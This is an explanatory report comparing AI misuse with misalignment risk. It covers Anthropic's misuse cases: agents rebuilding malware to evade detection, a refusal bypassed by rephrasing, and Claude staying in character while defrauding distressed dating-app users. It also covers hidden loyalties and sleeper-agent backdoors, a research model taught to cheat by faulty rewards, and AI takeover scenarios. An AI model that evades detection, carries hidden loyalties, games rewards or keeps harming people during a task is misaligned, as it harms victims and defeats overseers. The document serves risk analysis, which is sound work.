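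In the remaining cases, misuse is hard to tell from medical research. Claude Opus 5 drafted a grant application about viruses related to smallpox in about an hour. The proposed experiments included weakening a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. Two other projects redesigned toxins, largely with the stated aim of developing medicines. The filters mostly let this work through because Anthropic had designed them to keep beginners away from known biological weapons.

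These cases don't clearly count as misuse, because researchers can study how a virus spreads in order to make a vaccine, and outsiders don't know everything the projects' leaders wanted. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company doesn't see these cases as evidence that a biological attack is near. An AI-assisted attack that kills huge numbers of people is still hypothetical, although the researchers with the most relevant skills are clearly interested in AI.

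Filters kept the bird flu researcher away from Anthropic's better models, but they could not determine anyone's intentions, so the company now thinks that only vetted users should have access to the strongest biological capabilities. The operator behind the chikungunya request got around a ban by using new identities, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (2026). When Claude refused requests, the operator's platform had also redirected them to more permissive models, so a determined user whom one company refuses may simply turn to another.

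### Crime and espionage with AI agents

People have already used AI agents to commit computer crime on a large scale. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that suspected state-sponsored spies had used its models to carry out autonomous attacks. By September 2026 it had found every kind of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals, using the same method. In most of these operations, people chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen, while the agents did much of the work in between.

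One group, which Anthropic links to Russian state espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts and stole more than 300,000 identity records from a government authority in North Africa. Its AI agents checked whether security products detected the group's malware, and rebuilt it if they did. Previously, attackers had to spend time and money replacing detected tools. If AI agents can replace them almost for free, defenders lose part of that advantage, although defenders can also use AI to respond faster.

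Suspected members of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and demanding payment, also used Claude. They took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and got into an airline's systems holding tens of millions of passenger records. Criminals did such things before they had AI, but according to Anthropic, AI let them work faster and at a larger scale, with less need for skilled helpers.

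Anthropic closed the accounts only after the attackers had taken a great deal of data, so the word "blocked", which news reports often use for the misuse, is misleading for these thefts. Anthropic also selected its most notable cases and sees only what happens on its own systems, so the cases don't show how common such crimes are or exactly how much harm AI added.

Fraud needs even less skill than hacking. A studio in China used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on a network of dating apps that advertised its members as human. In two weeks of April 2026, the characters talked with at least 25,000 people, who had to pay to continue after using up their free allowance. Human workers handled video calls to make the apps convincing. Some users disclosed serious illness or distress, and in a few sampled exchanges Claude's reasoning identified the harm, yet it stayed in character.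 This is a clear case of misuse, because the studio needed a model that kept following its instructions.

Much larger computer attacks are still only a projection. In September 2026 Amodei warned that large groups of AI agents might be able to seize control of the internet soon, perhaps within months, and do billions of dollars in damage. The Los Angeles Times reported that some experts consider that far-fetched. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, dismisses the industry's doomsday arguments as science fiction that helps AI companies recruit. His criticism is of the worst-case scenarios and doesn't cast doubt on the data thefts.

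### Weapons and surveillance for states

Some users fall between criminals and governments. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* describes six cases in which people tried to use Claude to develop software for conventional weapons: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The context of the Yemeni case points to the Houthis, an armed movement backed by Iran.

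Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) tested how useful such help could be by having models write guidance software for a simulated drone. Claude Opus 5 did best. Its software hit a parked, brightly coloured vehicle on 80 percent of launches, but its success rate across all test settings was only 20 percent. No model could reliably handle camouflage or evasion. A real weapon also needs materials, factories and tests on actual hardware, so the software would help an armed force much more than a lone attacker.

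Surveillance has fewer physical obstacles. Many people have escaped government attention because paying analysts to read everything about them would have cost too much. In another of Anthropic's tests, models had to work out which social media accounts belonged to the same invented person. A typical set of posts was 37,000 words long, which would take a human analyst about two and a half hours just to read. Claude Mythos Preview finished its assessment in about 11 minutes.

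Several states have already used AI in place of employees they would otherwise have needed. According to Anthropic, one person in a Chinese operation that monitored religious leaders used Claude to do the work of a team of analysts. A unit in Iran claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year, and a second unit used Claude as its engineering department. In Mali, one customer, probably a consultant, used Claude to build most of a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. The customer had the warrant requirement removed from the part of the system that writes a file on any phone number.

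Claude refused some of the worst requests, such as one for help with covert interrogation. But a user linked to a Chinese police academy got around a refusal by rephrasing the request, and Claude then named ten private citizens for the police to "control". Closing an account can't undo work Claude has already done. The Malian system ran on the government's own premises with locally installed models, so it could keep running without Anthropic's permission.

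Outsiders can seldom tell how many people police have detained because of AI-assisted surveillance. The surveillance is already harmful, though, because agencies have used AI to compile files on people without their consent. In the known cases, AI replaced analysts, translators and programmers but not the police officers who make arrests, and that limit matters a great deal for the more extreme forms of misuse.

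### How a ruler could stop needing people

Even a dictator depends on thousands of people to collect taxes and guard prisons, and those people can refuse orders, warn the public or support a rival. Tom Davidson, who studies AI-enabled seizures of power at the research organisation Forethought, argues in an interview with 80,000 Hours that AI could remove this dependence.

The argument assumes that AI systems do what the people in control of them want. If such systems became as good as soldiers, officials, engineers and propagandists at their jobs, a leader could use them to replace people who might disobey. Each replacement would leave fewer people whose refusal could stop him, until he no longer needed to care much about what anyone else thought.

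A plot that needs 100 officers, each with a 5 percent chance of refusing and exposing it, would get past all of them only about 0.6 percent of the time. A plot that needs only 10 would do so about 60 percent of the time, and a plot that needs none has nobody to expose it from within. In practice, officers' decisions depend on one another, because many will join a coup once it seems to be winning. That helps explain how more than 200 military coups succeeded in the second half of the twentieth century. Plotters who used AI in place of officers would not need to win them over.

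Ordinary citizens could also lose influence. Davidson thinks the Industrial Revolution helped democracy because a country with an educated, free population had an advantage over its rivals. If AI did most of the work, a country could be rich and well armed without its citizens' labour, and a general strike would no longer threaten the government.

Davidson describes three routes to power, which a plotter could combine:

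- In a military coup, a group takes over existing armed forces, for example through a hidden access route in their AI systems. Such coups have rarely struck mature democracies, but AI could give those countries' armies a weakness they never had before.
- With "self-built hard power", a group uses AI to build its own weapons and economic strength until it can overthrow the government. Britain gained much of its empire through its industrial lead, though an overthrow from within one country would need a much faster change.
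- An elected leader can remove the limits on their own power step by step. Venezuela had been a fairly healthy democracy for 40 years before Hugo Chávez took office, and lost most of its checks and balances over the next one or two decades.

Nobody has yet seized a country in the way Davidson fears. Armies still need people to fight, maintain equipment and guard buildings, and robots would have to take over much of that work before a ruler could do without those people. This limits a military takeover more than a takeover by an elected leader, who may only need to watch opponents, flood the public with propaganda and replace uncooperative officials. China, Iran and Mali already have early forms of the surveillance such a leader would use.

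### Exclusive access and hidden loyalties

Davidson worries most about the AI developer itself. Training a leading model is so expensive that only a few companies can afford it, and governments might merge those companies' projects for security. If AI then took over AI research, the first company to automate it could quickly pull far ahead. That company would also no longer need its human researchers, who today might notice and report a plot. One person at the top could then direct how the company builds and uses its AI.

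Exclusive use of a superhuman AI system would be dangerous by itself. Davidson expects the computing power used to develop such a system could run hundreds of millions of copies of it. He estimates that a leader who secretly diverted one percent of that computing power could have the equivalent of a million brilliant people planning how to seize power.

Davidson considers control over how the systems are built even more frightening, because it would allow hidden loyalties. A model would appear to respect the law and serve the public while secretly working for one person. If that model designed later models, it could give them the same loyalty. Companies and armies would install these systems without knowing about this loyalty, and each system would wait for a chance to help the person it secretly worked for.

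A hidden loyalty is misuse from the point of view of the person who planted it, because the AI does what that person wants, but it would look like misalignment to the company's board or the army that bought the system. The result of the two-question test therefore depends on who counts as the user. Investigators might at first be unable to tell a secretly loyal AI from one that developed its own goal.

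Anthropic has already built a crude version in a "sleeper agents" experiment, where a model wrote secure code when told the year was 2023 and inserted weaknesses when told it was 2024. Davidson said that the models available at the time of the interview could not carry out a sophisticated secret plan, and that extensive testing would probably reveal one. But he knew of no robust way to find every possible trigger.

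He also compares hidden loyalties directly with the worry about AI's own goals. An AI that schemes for itself would have to acquire its secret agenda by accident, whereas skilled people could work deliberately to install a hidden loyalty and to defeat the tests for it. He concludes that if accidental scheming is possible, hidden loyalties must be technically more plausible. That seems right about what people could build, but it doesn't follow that hidden loyalties are more likely to occur. A hidden loyalty requires someone with the access and the will to plant it, and training that installs it correctly. An accidental goal requires neither, so it could appear in any company that trains powerful agents.

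### Near-monopoly and rival powers

Friederich argued in 2023 that people with a monopoly or near-monopoly on aligned AI that outperformed humans at all intellectual work might have power "far superior to that provided by any technology today". Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, who quote him, add that such people could take control covertly or manipulate the public into welcoming them as leaders. They think no human can plausibly be trusted with so much power. Better alignment would not remove this danger, because it requires an AI that reliably follows its controllers' wishes.

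The usual reply is that rivals would stop anyone who tried. In autumn 2026 nobody had a near-monopoly. In Anthropic's tests, the openly available Chinese model Kimi K3 was well behind the best Claude models at guiding drones, but it was about as good as Claude Sonnet 5 at locating people from their photographs and close to the best models on the easier tests of linking accounts. A ruler who relied on AI would therefore face opponents with useful AI of their own. Friederich's conclusion applies to a possible future in which one group no longer faces such competition.

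Rival powers may deter a government from conquering its neighbours, as nuclear powers have deterred one another, but they have often left dictators alone within their own borders. Competition between countries could therefore end with several permanent dictatorships instead of one. If several people inside a country can use equally powerful AI, they may restrain one another, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that any one of them could try to subjugate the rest.

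Competition could also disappear if one developer's lead grew fast enough. Davidson thinks a small lead could become a large one within a year once AI does the research. This is a forecast, and shortages of chips, electricity or experimental data could slow the leader down. The risk of a power grab therefore depends heavily on how closely other developers follow, which outsiders can partly measure.

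The safeguards that work against swindlers do little here. A filter can block a customer's request, but the head of the company may be able to switch it off, and nobody monitors the person who reads the monitoring reports. Davidson suggests dividing authority instead. AI could do the work of individual research teams while people continued to oversee each team, and barriers could prevent one person from altering the whole system. Companies could also publish their best assessments of what their models can do and of the risk from insiders. These measures would require companies to keep people in positions where AI could work faster, and a company in a close race would be tempted to replace them.

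## How to weigh the two risks when reducing one can raise the other

Research that makes AI more obedient protects people from AI with its own goals, but it also gives a better tool to the head of an AI company who wants to seize power. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call this the alignment dilemma. A misaligned AI far more capable than any human may take control of society, while an aligned one will do what the people who control it want, even if they want to rule everyone else.

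They think the dilemma can be escaped. Alignment is always with somebody, and an AI aligned with everyone whose interests count would have no outsiders to harm. Alignment also comes in degrees. An AI might be aligned enough not to overthrow anyone, yet too unreliable to carry out a dictator's long campaign. In the worst case, an AI could still break free but also follow orders well enough to carry out a single catastrophic attack. Whether better alignment leads to more misuse therefore depends on the methods developers use.

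Whether reducing one risk raises the other also depends on whether an AI follows its owner's changing wishes. Suppose a general buys a system to defend the border, and a year later he decides to overthrow the government. If training fixed the original aim, the system won't help him, but a system that follows whatever he currently wants will. However, an honest government that signs a peace treaty may be unable to redirect the fixed system. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung leave open which kind of alignment current methods produce.

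### How alignment methods can help a misuser

Developers often train models on ratings from people or, in a method called constitutional AI, from another AI model. They usually want the model to be helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty also benefit someone planning a poisoning, who needs a model that follows instructions and gives accurate information. Only the harmlessness training hinders him, and attackers can often get around it with jailbreaks or overwrite it with a small amount of further training. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" acknowledges that its method also makes it easier to train "pernicious systems".

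In representation engineering, researchers can, for example, identify the pattern in a model's internal activity that goes with honesty and insert it to make the model more honest. Anyone with the same access can insert the opposite pattern and make the model deceive people. Corrigibility, which means that a system accepts correction from people, has a similar weakness, because whoever controls the corrections can give the system a new purpose.

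Any customer can try a jailbreak. Further training requires a company's permission or a copy of the weights, and representation engineering requires access to the model's internals. The developer has all of this access from the start, so Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider misuse by developers the most straightforward case. A government could also force developers to do what it wants.

The conclusion is tentative, since it rests on only a few methods and mainly on reasoning about how they work. Better alignment can also reduce some misuse, because a model that reliably follows its developer's rules will refuse more of the requests that swindlers make. This shifts power from millions of customers to the few people who write the rules, which is an improvement if the main fear is terrorism but may make things worse if it is a coup.

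### Measures against both dangers

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect many social measures to reduce both dangers. Outside experts could examine a model thoroughly before its release, and courts could hold companies liable for harm. Companies that rent out computing power could check their customers' identities. Less competition would also help, because companies in a hurry neglect both safeguards against criminals and tests for misalignment. None of these measures makes a model more obedient, so there is no obvious reason why reducing one danger should increase the other.

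If a government merged all the leading AI projects into one, it would end the race but give a single group the near-monopoly that makes a power grab easier. An agreement that slowed several independent developers equally would avoid this, though it would be harder to negotiate.

Some technical work also avoids much of the trade-off. Robustness research aims to keep a model's behaviour stable when it meets unfamiliar or hostile inputs. If it succeeded, jailbreaks would stop working, although a robust model with a bad goal might be harder to correct. AI control methods limit the damage a model can do even if it tries to subvert its supervisors. For example, a company might have a second system check the model's commands before they run. This protects against a misaligned model without giving anyone finer control over its aims, which is why Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung want more research of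 this kind.

Other choices do force a trade-off. Publishing a model's weights lets independent researchers study its safety and prevents a few companies from keeping powerful AI to themselves, but it also lets criminals remove its safeguards. Making an AI less autonomous reduces the danger from its own goals, but it might also make the AI less likely to resist a criminal's orders, as GPT-5.5 did when it warned a dishonest founder's investors.

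The two dangers also differ in when people can act against them. Misuse depends on who has access, what they want and who is watching them, and a society can change all of these after a model's release. A sudden takeover by a far more capable AI would leave no such opportunity, so measures against it have to work beforehand. If companies and governments instead handed over control gradually, one decision at a time, people would have more chances to reverse course.

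### A formula for the trade-off

Let *m* be the chance that powerful AI is misaligned, *t* the chance of catastrophe if it is, and *u* the chance of catastrophic misuse if it is not. The total risk is then

*mt* + (1 − *m*)*u*.

Suppose that *m* is 0.3, *t* is 0.2 and *u* is 0.1. Misalignment contributes 0.06 and misuse 0.07, for a total of 0.13. The table shows what different improvements would achieve, first with these numbers and then with a lower *t*. All the numbers are invented to show how the formula behaves.

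| Change | Total risk if *t* = 0.2 | Total risk if *t* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.130 | 0.085 |
| Halve *m* (better alignment) | 0.115 | 0.0925 |
| Halve *t* (better containment of misaligned AI) | 0.100 | 0.0775 |
| Halve *u* (less misuse) | 0.095 | 0.050 |
| Cut both *t* and *u* by a quarter | 0.0975 | 0.064 |

In the second column of results, better alignment raises the total risk. Lowering *m* turns some misaligned AI into aligned AI, which replaces a risk of *t* with a risk of *u*. This reduces the total only if *t* is larger than *u*. Someone who thinks that misaligned AI would seldom cause a catastrophe, but that obedient AI would often tempt a dictator, should therefore hesitate before funding only alignment research. The other changes in the table reduce the total whatever the numbers are.

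The formula leaves out the risk that people will misuse an imperfectly aligned AI. Criminals and spies used Claude for data theft in the same year that other Claude models broke into companies during tests. If *t* is 0.05 and misaligned AI also carries a 0.06 chance of catastrophic misuse, the combined risk from misaligned AI is 0.11. The total risk is then 0.103, and halving *m* lowers it to 0.1015, so better alignment again reduces the total, but only slightly.

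Another correction works in the opposite direction. If the research that halves *m* also makes AI a better weapon, *u* will rise. With the original numbers, an increase in *u* from 0.10 to 0.12 would bring the total to 0.132, a little worse than before the research. Alignment research is therefore safer when somebody also works to keep *u* down.

### Whether a human takeover would be worse

The formula counts every catastrophe as equally bad. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, compares the world after an AI takes over with the world after a person or small group uses AI to take over. He thinks both risks are serious but leans towards thinking the AI takeover would be less bad. He presents this as a rough research note and is not very confident in the conclusion.

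Davidson begins by arguing that evolution often favored people who were selfish when they could get away with it, and that selfishness still benefits many people. Society punishes some of it but can't see people's thoughts or watch them constantly. Developers can monitor an AI far more closely and can use a great deal of training to reward kindness and honesty. Davidson considered current models kinder, more patient and more honest than most people, but he was writing in January 2025, before the break-ins of 2026.

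Davidson recognises that the comparison should be between AIs and people who would seize a country, because most people would never do so. If an AI takes over, its training has failed in some important way, and nobody knows how strange its values might be. Davidson replies that the failure might be narrow, since training could have taught the AI to care about human welfare without teaching it to accept human control. He also expects AI to think in concepts that people recognise, so he doubts that its goals would be truly alien.

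The people most likely to seize power are probably self-obsessed and ruthless. A ruler with nothing left to gain might treat others better, since much cruelty serves to win or keep power, but some people are cruel out of sadism or revenge. An AI with alien goals would have no reason to make people suffer for its own satisfaction, and developers will try not to reward sadism or vengefulness. Davidson considers this an important reason to fear a human ruler more, because a world of deliberate torture could be worse than an empty one.

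He also thinks that an AI able to take over would have to be extremely competent and would avoid terrible blunders, for example in handling threats. He calls this "a very big deal", but grants that a human who followed an AI's advice could do equally well. Anyone who used AI to seize power would have that advice, so an AI takeover would be better in this respect only if the human ruler ignored it.

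Davidson's strongest doubts are about future training. He expects developers to run out of internet text and train agents mostly on automated tasks, such as programming and AI research, with automatic rewards. This would favour drives such as making progress every minute and using resources well. An AI with those drives might use the future for something "mostly without any value from a human perspective". He still expects some training in kindness to have an effect. The attack on Hugging Face makes his doubt more serious, because faulty rewards of this kind had taught the research model to cheat.

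People who fear alien goals think that an AI takeover could leave nothing of value. Yudkowsky and Soares think that caring about people in the right way is a very narrow target that an AI would probably miss. A human tyrant, though, usually shares some ordinary human tastes, such as love, games and friendship, and wants living subjects. In a comment on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, the LessWrong copy of Davidson's note, someone who had been at the Center on Long-Term Risk recalls that several people had earlier considered the question and concluded that a human takeover would probably be better on average.

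Some invented scores show where the two sides disagree. A future made by free people scores 1, and a future with nothing of value scores 0. Suppose that a future under a human ruler scores 0.5 on average, and that one under an AI scores 0.8 if the AI shares enough human values and 0 if it doesn't. The AI takeover is then less bad only if the chance of shared values is above 62.5 percent. If there is also a one in ten chance that the human ruler is a sadist whose world scores −3, the human average falls to 0.15 and the threshold falls to about 19 percent. The answer depends on the values of a future AI and on how much worse than nothing a cruel world would be, and nobody has measured either.

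Davidson judges a takeover by how well the winner would use the whole future. A reader who cares most about people alive today will instead ask who is more likely to kill them, which favours a human ruler over an AI. Davidson also compares only takeovers. Criminals could use AI to cause a pandemic that kills millions but leaves the survivors free to rebuild. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won’t* likewise describes cyberattacks and attempts to build bioweapons as crises that could kill people without ending civilisation.

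We can include severity in the formula by multiplying *t* and *u* by how bad each outcome would be. In the first example, *t* is twice as large as *u*, so better alignment still reduces the expected harm unless a catastrophe from misaligned AI would be less than half as bad as one from misuse. Even someone who agrees with Davidson may not think the difference in severity is that large.

### Estimates that separate the causes

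Most published risk estimates cover AI as a whole. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, come closest to a direct comparison of the two risks. In late 2025 they surveyed 272 experts over three rounds. The experts explained their answers, read one another's reasons and could revise their answers. Each expert estimated the chance that the risks they knew most about would cause a catastrophe by late 2030, such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the worldwide collapse of democracy.

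| Risk | If existing practices continue | With practical, cost-effective measures |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | about 17% | 7% |

The panel gave weapons and cyberattacks, which people carry out with AI, a slightly higher percentage than misalignment. The lead is too small to be strong evidence, since the uncertainty range for weapons and cyberattacks runs from 15 to 27.5 percent. Only part of the power centralisation category is misuse, because it includes unfair but lawful concentration of wealth as well as power grabs. The panel gave 21.5 percent to a separate category, dangerous capabilities, which covers harm from misuse, misalignment and accidents.

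The right-hand column is more useful for deciding what to do. The experts thought sensible measures would cut the two risks by nearly the same proportion, about 43 percent for weapons and cyberattacks and about 47 percent for misalignment. They expected the largest proportional fall, more than half, in the danger from competition. But each expert was free to imagine different measures, and Saeri and colleagues warn that risks with higher starting figures had more room to fall.

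The panel's absolute figures are less reliable. Even with the measures in place, the experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5 percent chance of causing catastrophe. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's website, lists exposure to toxic content among those risks. This suggests that the panel interpreted "catastrophe" broadly or was reluctant to give very small numbers. A cyberattack can also do $100 billion of damage without killing anyone, so the results are a poor guide to the risk of extinction.

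Another survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), asked about a much greater loss of life: the death of more than a tenth of the people alive within five years. If AI progresses slowly, the median expert puts the chance of such a catastrophe from AI at 0.08 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2100. If progress by 2030 is rapid, the figures rise to 1 and 10 percent. The experts don't divide these figures between misuse and misalignment, but the gap between the scenarios suggests that they think the risk depends heavily on how capable AI becomes.

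The survey also asked about smaller disasters that kill at least 50 people or cost $100 billion. The median expert gave such an event a 62 percent chance by 2050. Forecasters most often named cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure as likely causes, followed by military systems. They put deliberate human use of AI as a weapon in a lower tier. Most cyberattacks are also misuse, though, so this ranking doesn't mean forecasters played down misuse. Infrastructure errors are usually malfunctions with no objective behind them, so they don't support the worry about AI's own goals.

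In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the following hundred years at 1 in 10 from unaligned AI and 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics. These estimates support greater concern about AI's own goals, but a pandemic is only one form that misuse could take. They were also Ord's personal judgment, made years before anyone could study agents like those of 2026.

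Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent for human extinction probably reflects his worry about misaligned superintelligence, but it doesn't exclude extinction caused by people using AI to kill. According to Hegemon's *We're all going to die?*, commentators then cited estimates of 10 to 20 percent from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and 10 to 25 percent from Amodei. None of these estimates is broken down by cause.

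The main danger may be that people could lose control through a long series of competitive decisions, rather than through misuse or an AI's own goals. The forum post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* guesses that this is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, consider failure to end AI races the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because a race can also lead a company to release a misaligned system.

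### RAND's study of extinction

In 2025, researchers at the RAND Corporation examined how AI could physically cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate. They found that extinction through AI was possible but extremely difficult, according to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*. Michael Vermeer, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that he finds pandemics and nuclear war more tangible concerns than AI doom.

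Summaries of the RAND study differ on whether climate change could cause extinction. ConsumerAffairs reports that pandemics are a bigger threat than nuclear war or climate change, and lists both of those as unlikely to cause extinction. Breakthrough Journal reports that RAND considered extinction through the climate plausible, because an AI might secretly produce huge amounts of potent greenhouse gases. RAND excluded nuclear extinction because the world has too few usable warheads, although a war could still kill hundreds of millions or billions of people. The Breakthrough Journal article questions why an AI that could secretly take over factories to make gases couldn't also make more warheads. It also objects to using extinction as the standard, since a nuclear war that left survivors would still be an unthinkable disaster.

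When comparing misuse with AI's own goals, the conditions that would let AI cause great devastation matter more than the methods it would use. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), AI could do so if someone programmed it to, gave it access to critical systems and let it make decisions. A murderous person could do the programming, and an AI with a harmful goal of its own might not need it. Access and the power to make decisions matter in both cases, so keeping AI away from critical systems would protect against both.

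The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that an AI that stayed in control of the world could take as long as it liked to kill everyone. People have carried out genocides with simple technology once they controlled a population. The objection is a fair criticism of any study that looks for a single event that could cause extinction. But it doesn't show that an AI could gain such control, and an AI that had it might not want to kill anyone. RAND's findings are therefore much stronger evidence against quick extinction than against a takeover.

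### The case against such numbers

*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay from AI as Normal Technology that was reposted in 2026, argues that nobody has derived these probabilities from a validated model. If someone claimed an 80 percent chance that aliens would land within ten years, people would ask for the evidence, but they often accept an estimate about AI as knowledge because it is given as a percentage. The essay objects to governments restricting people's freedom on the basis of estimates that nobody can justify to the public. It doesn't object to forecasting in general, and one of its writers advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel.

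Estimates of the existential risk from AI vary widely. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* cites a December 2024 survey of researchers in which a quarter put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 25 percent or more. In The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), the philosopher Carissa Véliz writes that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless", though she suspects that the low ones are closer to the truth.

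Some of the disagreement is only about what the question means. The forum post *Stop talking about p(doom)* points out that "p(doom)", the popular name for these estimates, can mean the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years, within two hundred years, or soon after someone builds a superintelligence. A commenter on Hanania's article says optimists may be counting on governments to restrict AI. If so, their low estimates are not a reason to leave it unrestricted.

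Forecasters normally learn from their errors, but nobody could learn from a failed forecast about extinction. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes a partial solution. The Automatic AI Risks Outlook project has AI systems forecast both small and very large disasters from AI. The systems put the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2050 below 5 percent. People will be able to check the forecasts about smaller disasters, such as a thousand deaths or a billion pounds of damage, and the results may tell them something about the larger risks. But a good record on small disasters would still be limited evidence about large ones, particularly for misaligned AI, which might behave well until it was powerful enough to do otherwise.

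The possibility of extinction also distorts calculations of expected harm. A one in a million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, so even a wild guess can outweigh a well-documented danger. Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* recommends the example of the scientists who feared in 1942 that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and then calculated that the reaction could not sustain itself. That is the right attitude, but those scientists could rely on known physics. Nobody has equations for the goals that training will produce, and the nearest substitute is experiments with AI agents.

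These objections are good reasons not to treat 10 percent as a measurement. But people still have to compare the risks, because a government that funds biosecurity and neglects AI control has compared them, even if it never wrote down a number. Estimates are most useful for finding out which beliefs a decision depends on. For example, alignment research alone is a good investment if *t* is clearly larger than *u*, and nobody needs to know either value exactly to see that.

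### Choosing where to put effort

The larger risk isn't always the better one to reduce first. With the formula's original numbers, misuse contributes only slightly more risk than misalignment, yet halving *u* prevents more than twice as much as halving *m*, because better alignment turns some of the misalignment risk into misuse risk. Halving *t* prevents twice as much as halving *m* and doesn't increase misuse risk. Any of these rankings could reverse after accounting for the money and effort each reduction would require, which nobody knows.

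The calculation can be repeated with the beliefs of people one disagrees with. With *t* still at 0.2 and *u* at 0.1, suppose an optimist puts *m* at 0.05 and a pessimist puts it at 0.8. Halving *t* reduces the risk by 0.005 on the optimist's view and by 0.08 on the pessimist's, sixteen times as much. Halving *u* reduces it by 0.0475 and 0.01 respectively, a less than fivefold difference. The value of work against misuse therefore varies less between the two views, while work against misaligned AI is valuable mainly if the pessimist is right. Someone who finds both views equally credible should average the results rather than ignore the pessimist's. The averages are about 0.043 for halving *t* and 0.029 for halving *u*.

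Measures that reduce both dangers are a good first choice for anyone who can't decide between them. Protecting model weights, for example, makes it harder for thieves to steal a dangerous system and for the system to copy itself elsewhere. Tests by outsiders can reveal a model that helps with weapons as well as one that deceives its supervisors. But a measure against both isn't always better than a specialised one. Cutting both *t* and *u* by a tenth would lower the total risk by 0.013, while halving *u* alone would lower it by 0.035.

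Which risk a person should work on also depends on their skills. A virologist may do more good by improving the screening of DNA orders than by switching to AI research, even if she thinks misaligned AI is the greater danger. A programmer who could work on either alignment or control has more reason to compare them, and should ask who would own the improved system. Alignment research at a company with independent checks on its leaders carries less risk of misuse than the same research for a government that imprisons its critics.

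Saeri and colleagues found that experts consider the public and the users of AI the most vulnerable, and developers and governments the most responsible for protecting them. A company that delays a release to make it safer pays for the delay alone, while everyone shares the benefit, so goodwill is unlikely to be enough. Most people will never train or secure a model, so the most useful step for them is probably to support enforceable rules on testing, security and liability, which they can do without first choosing between the two worries.
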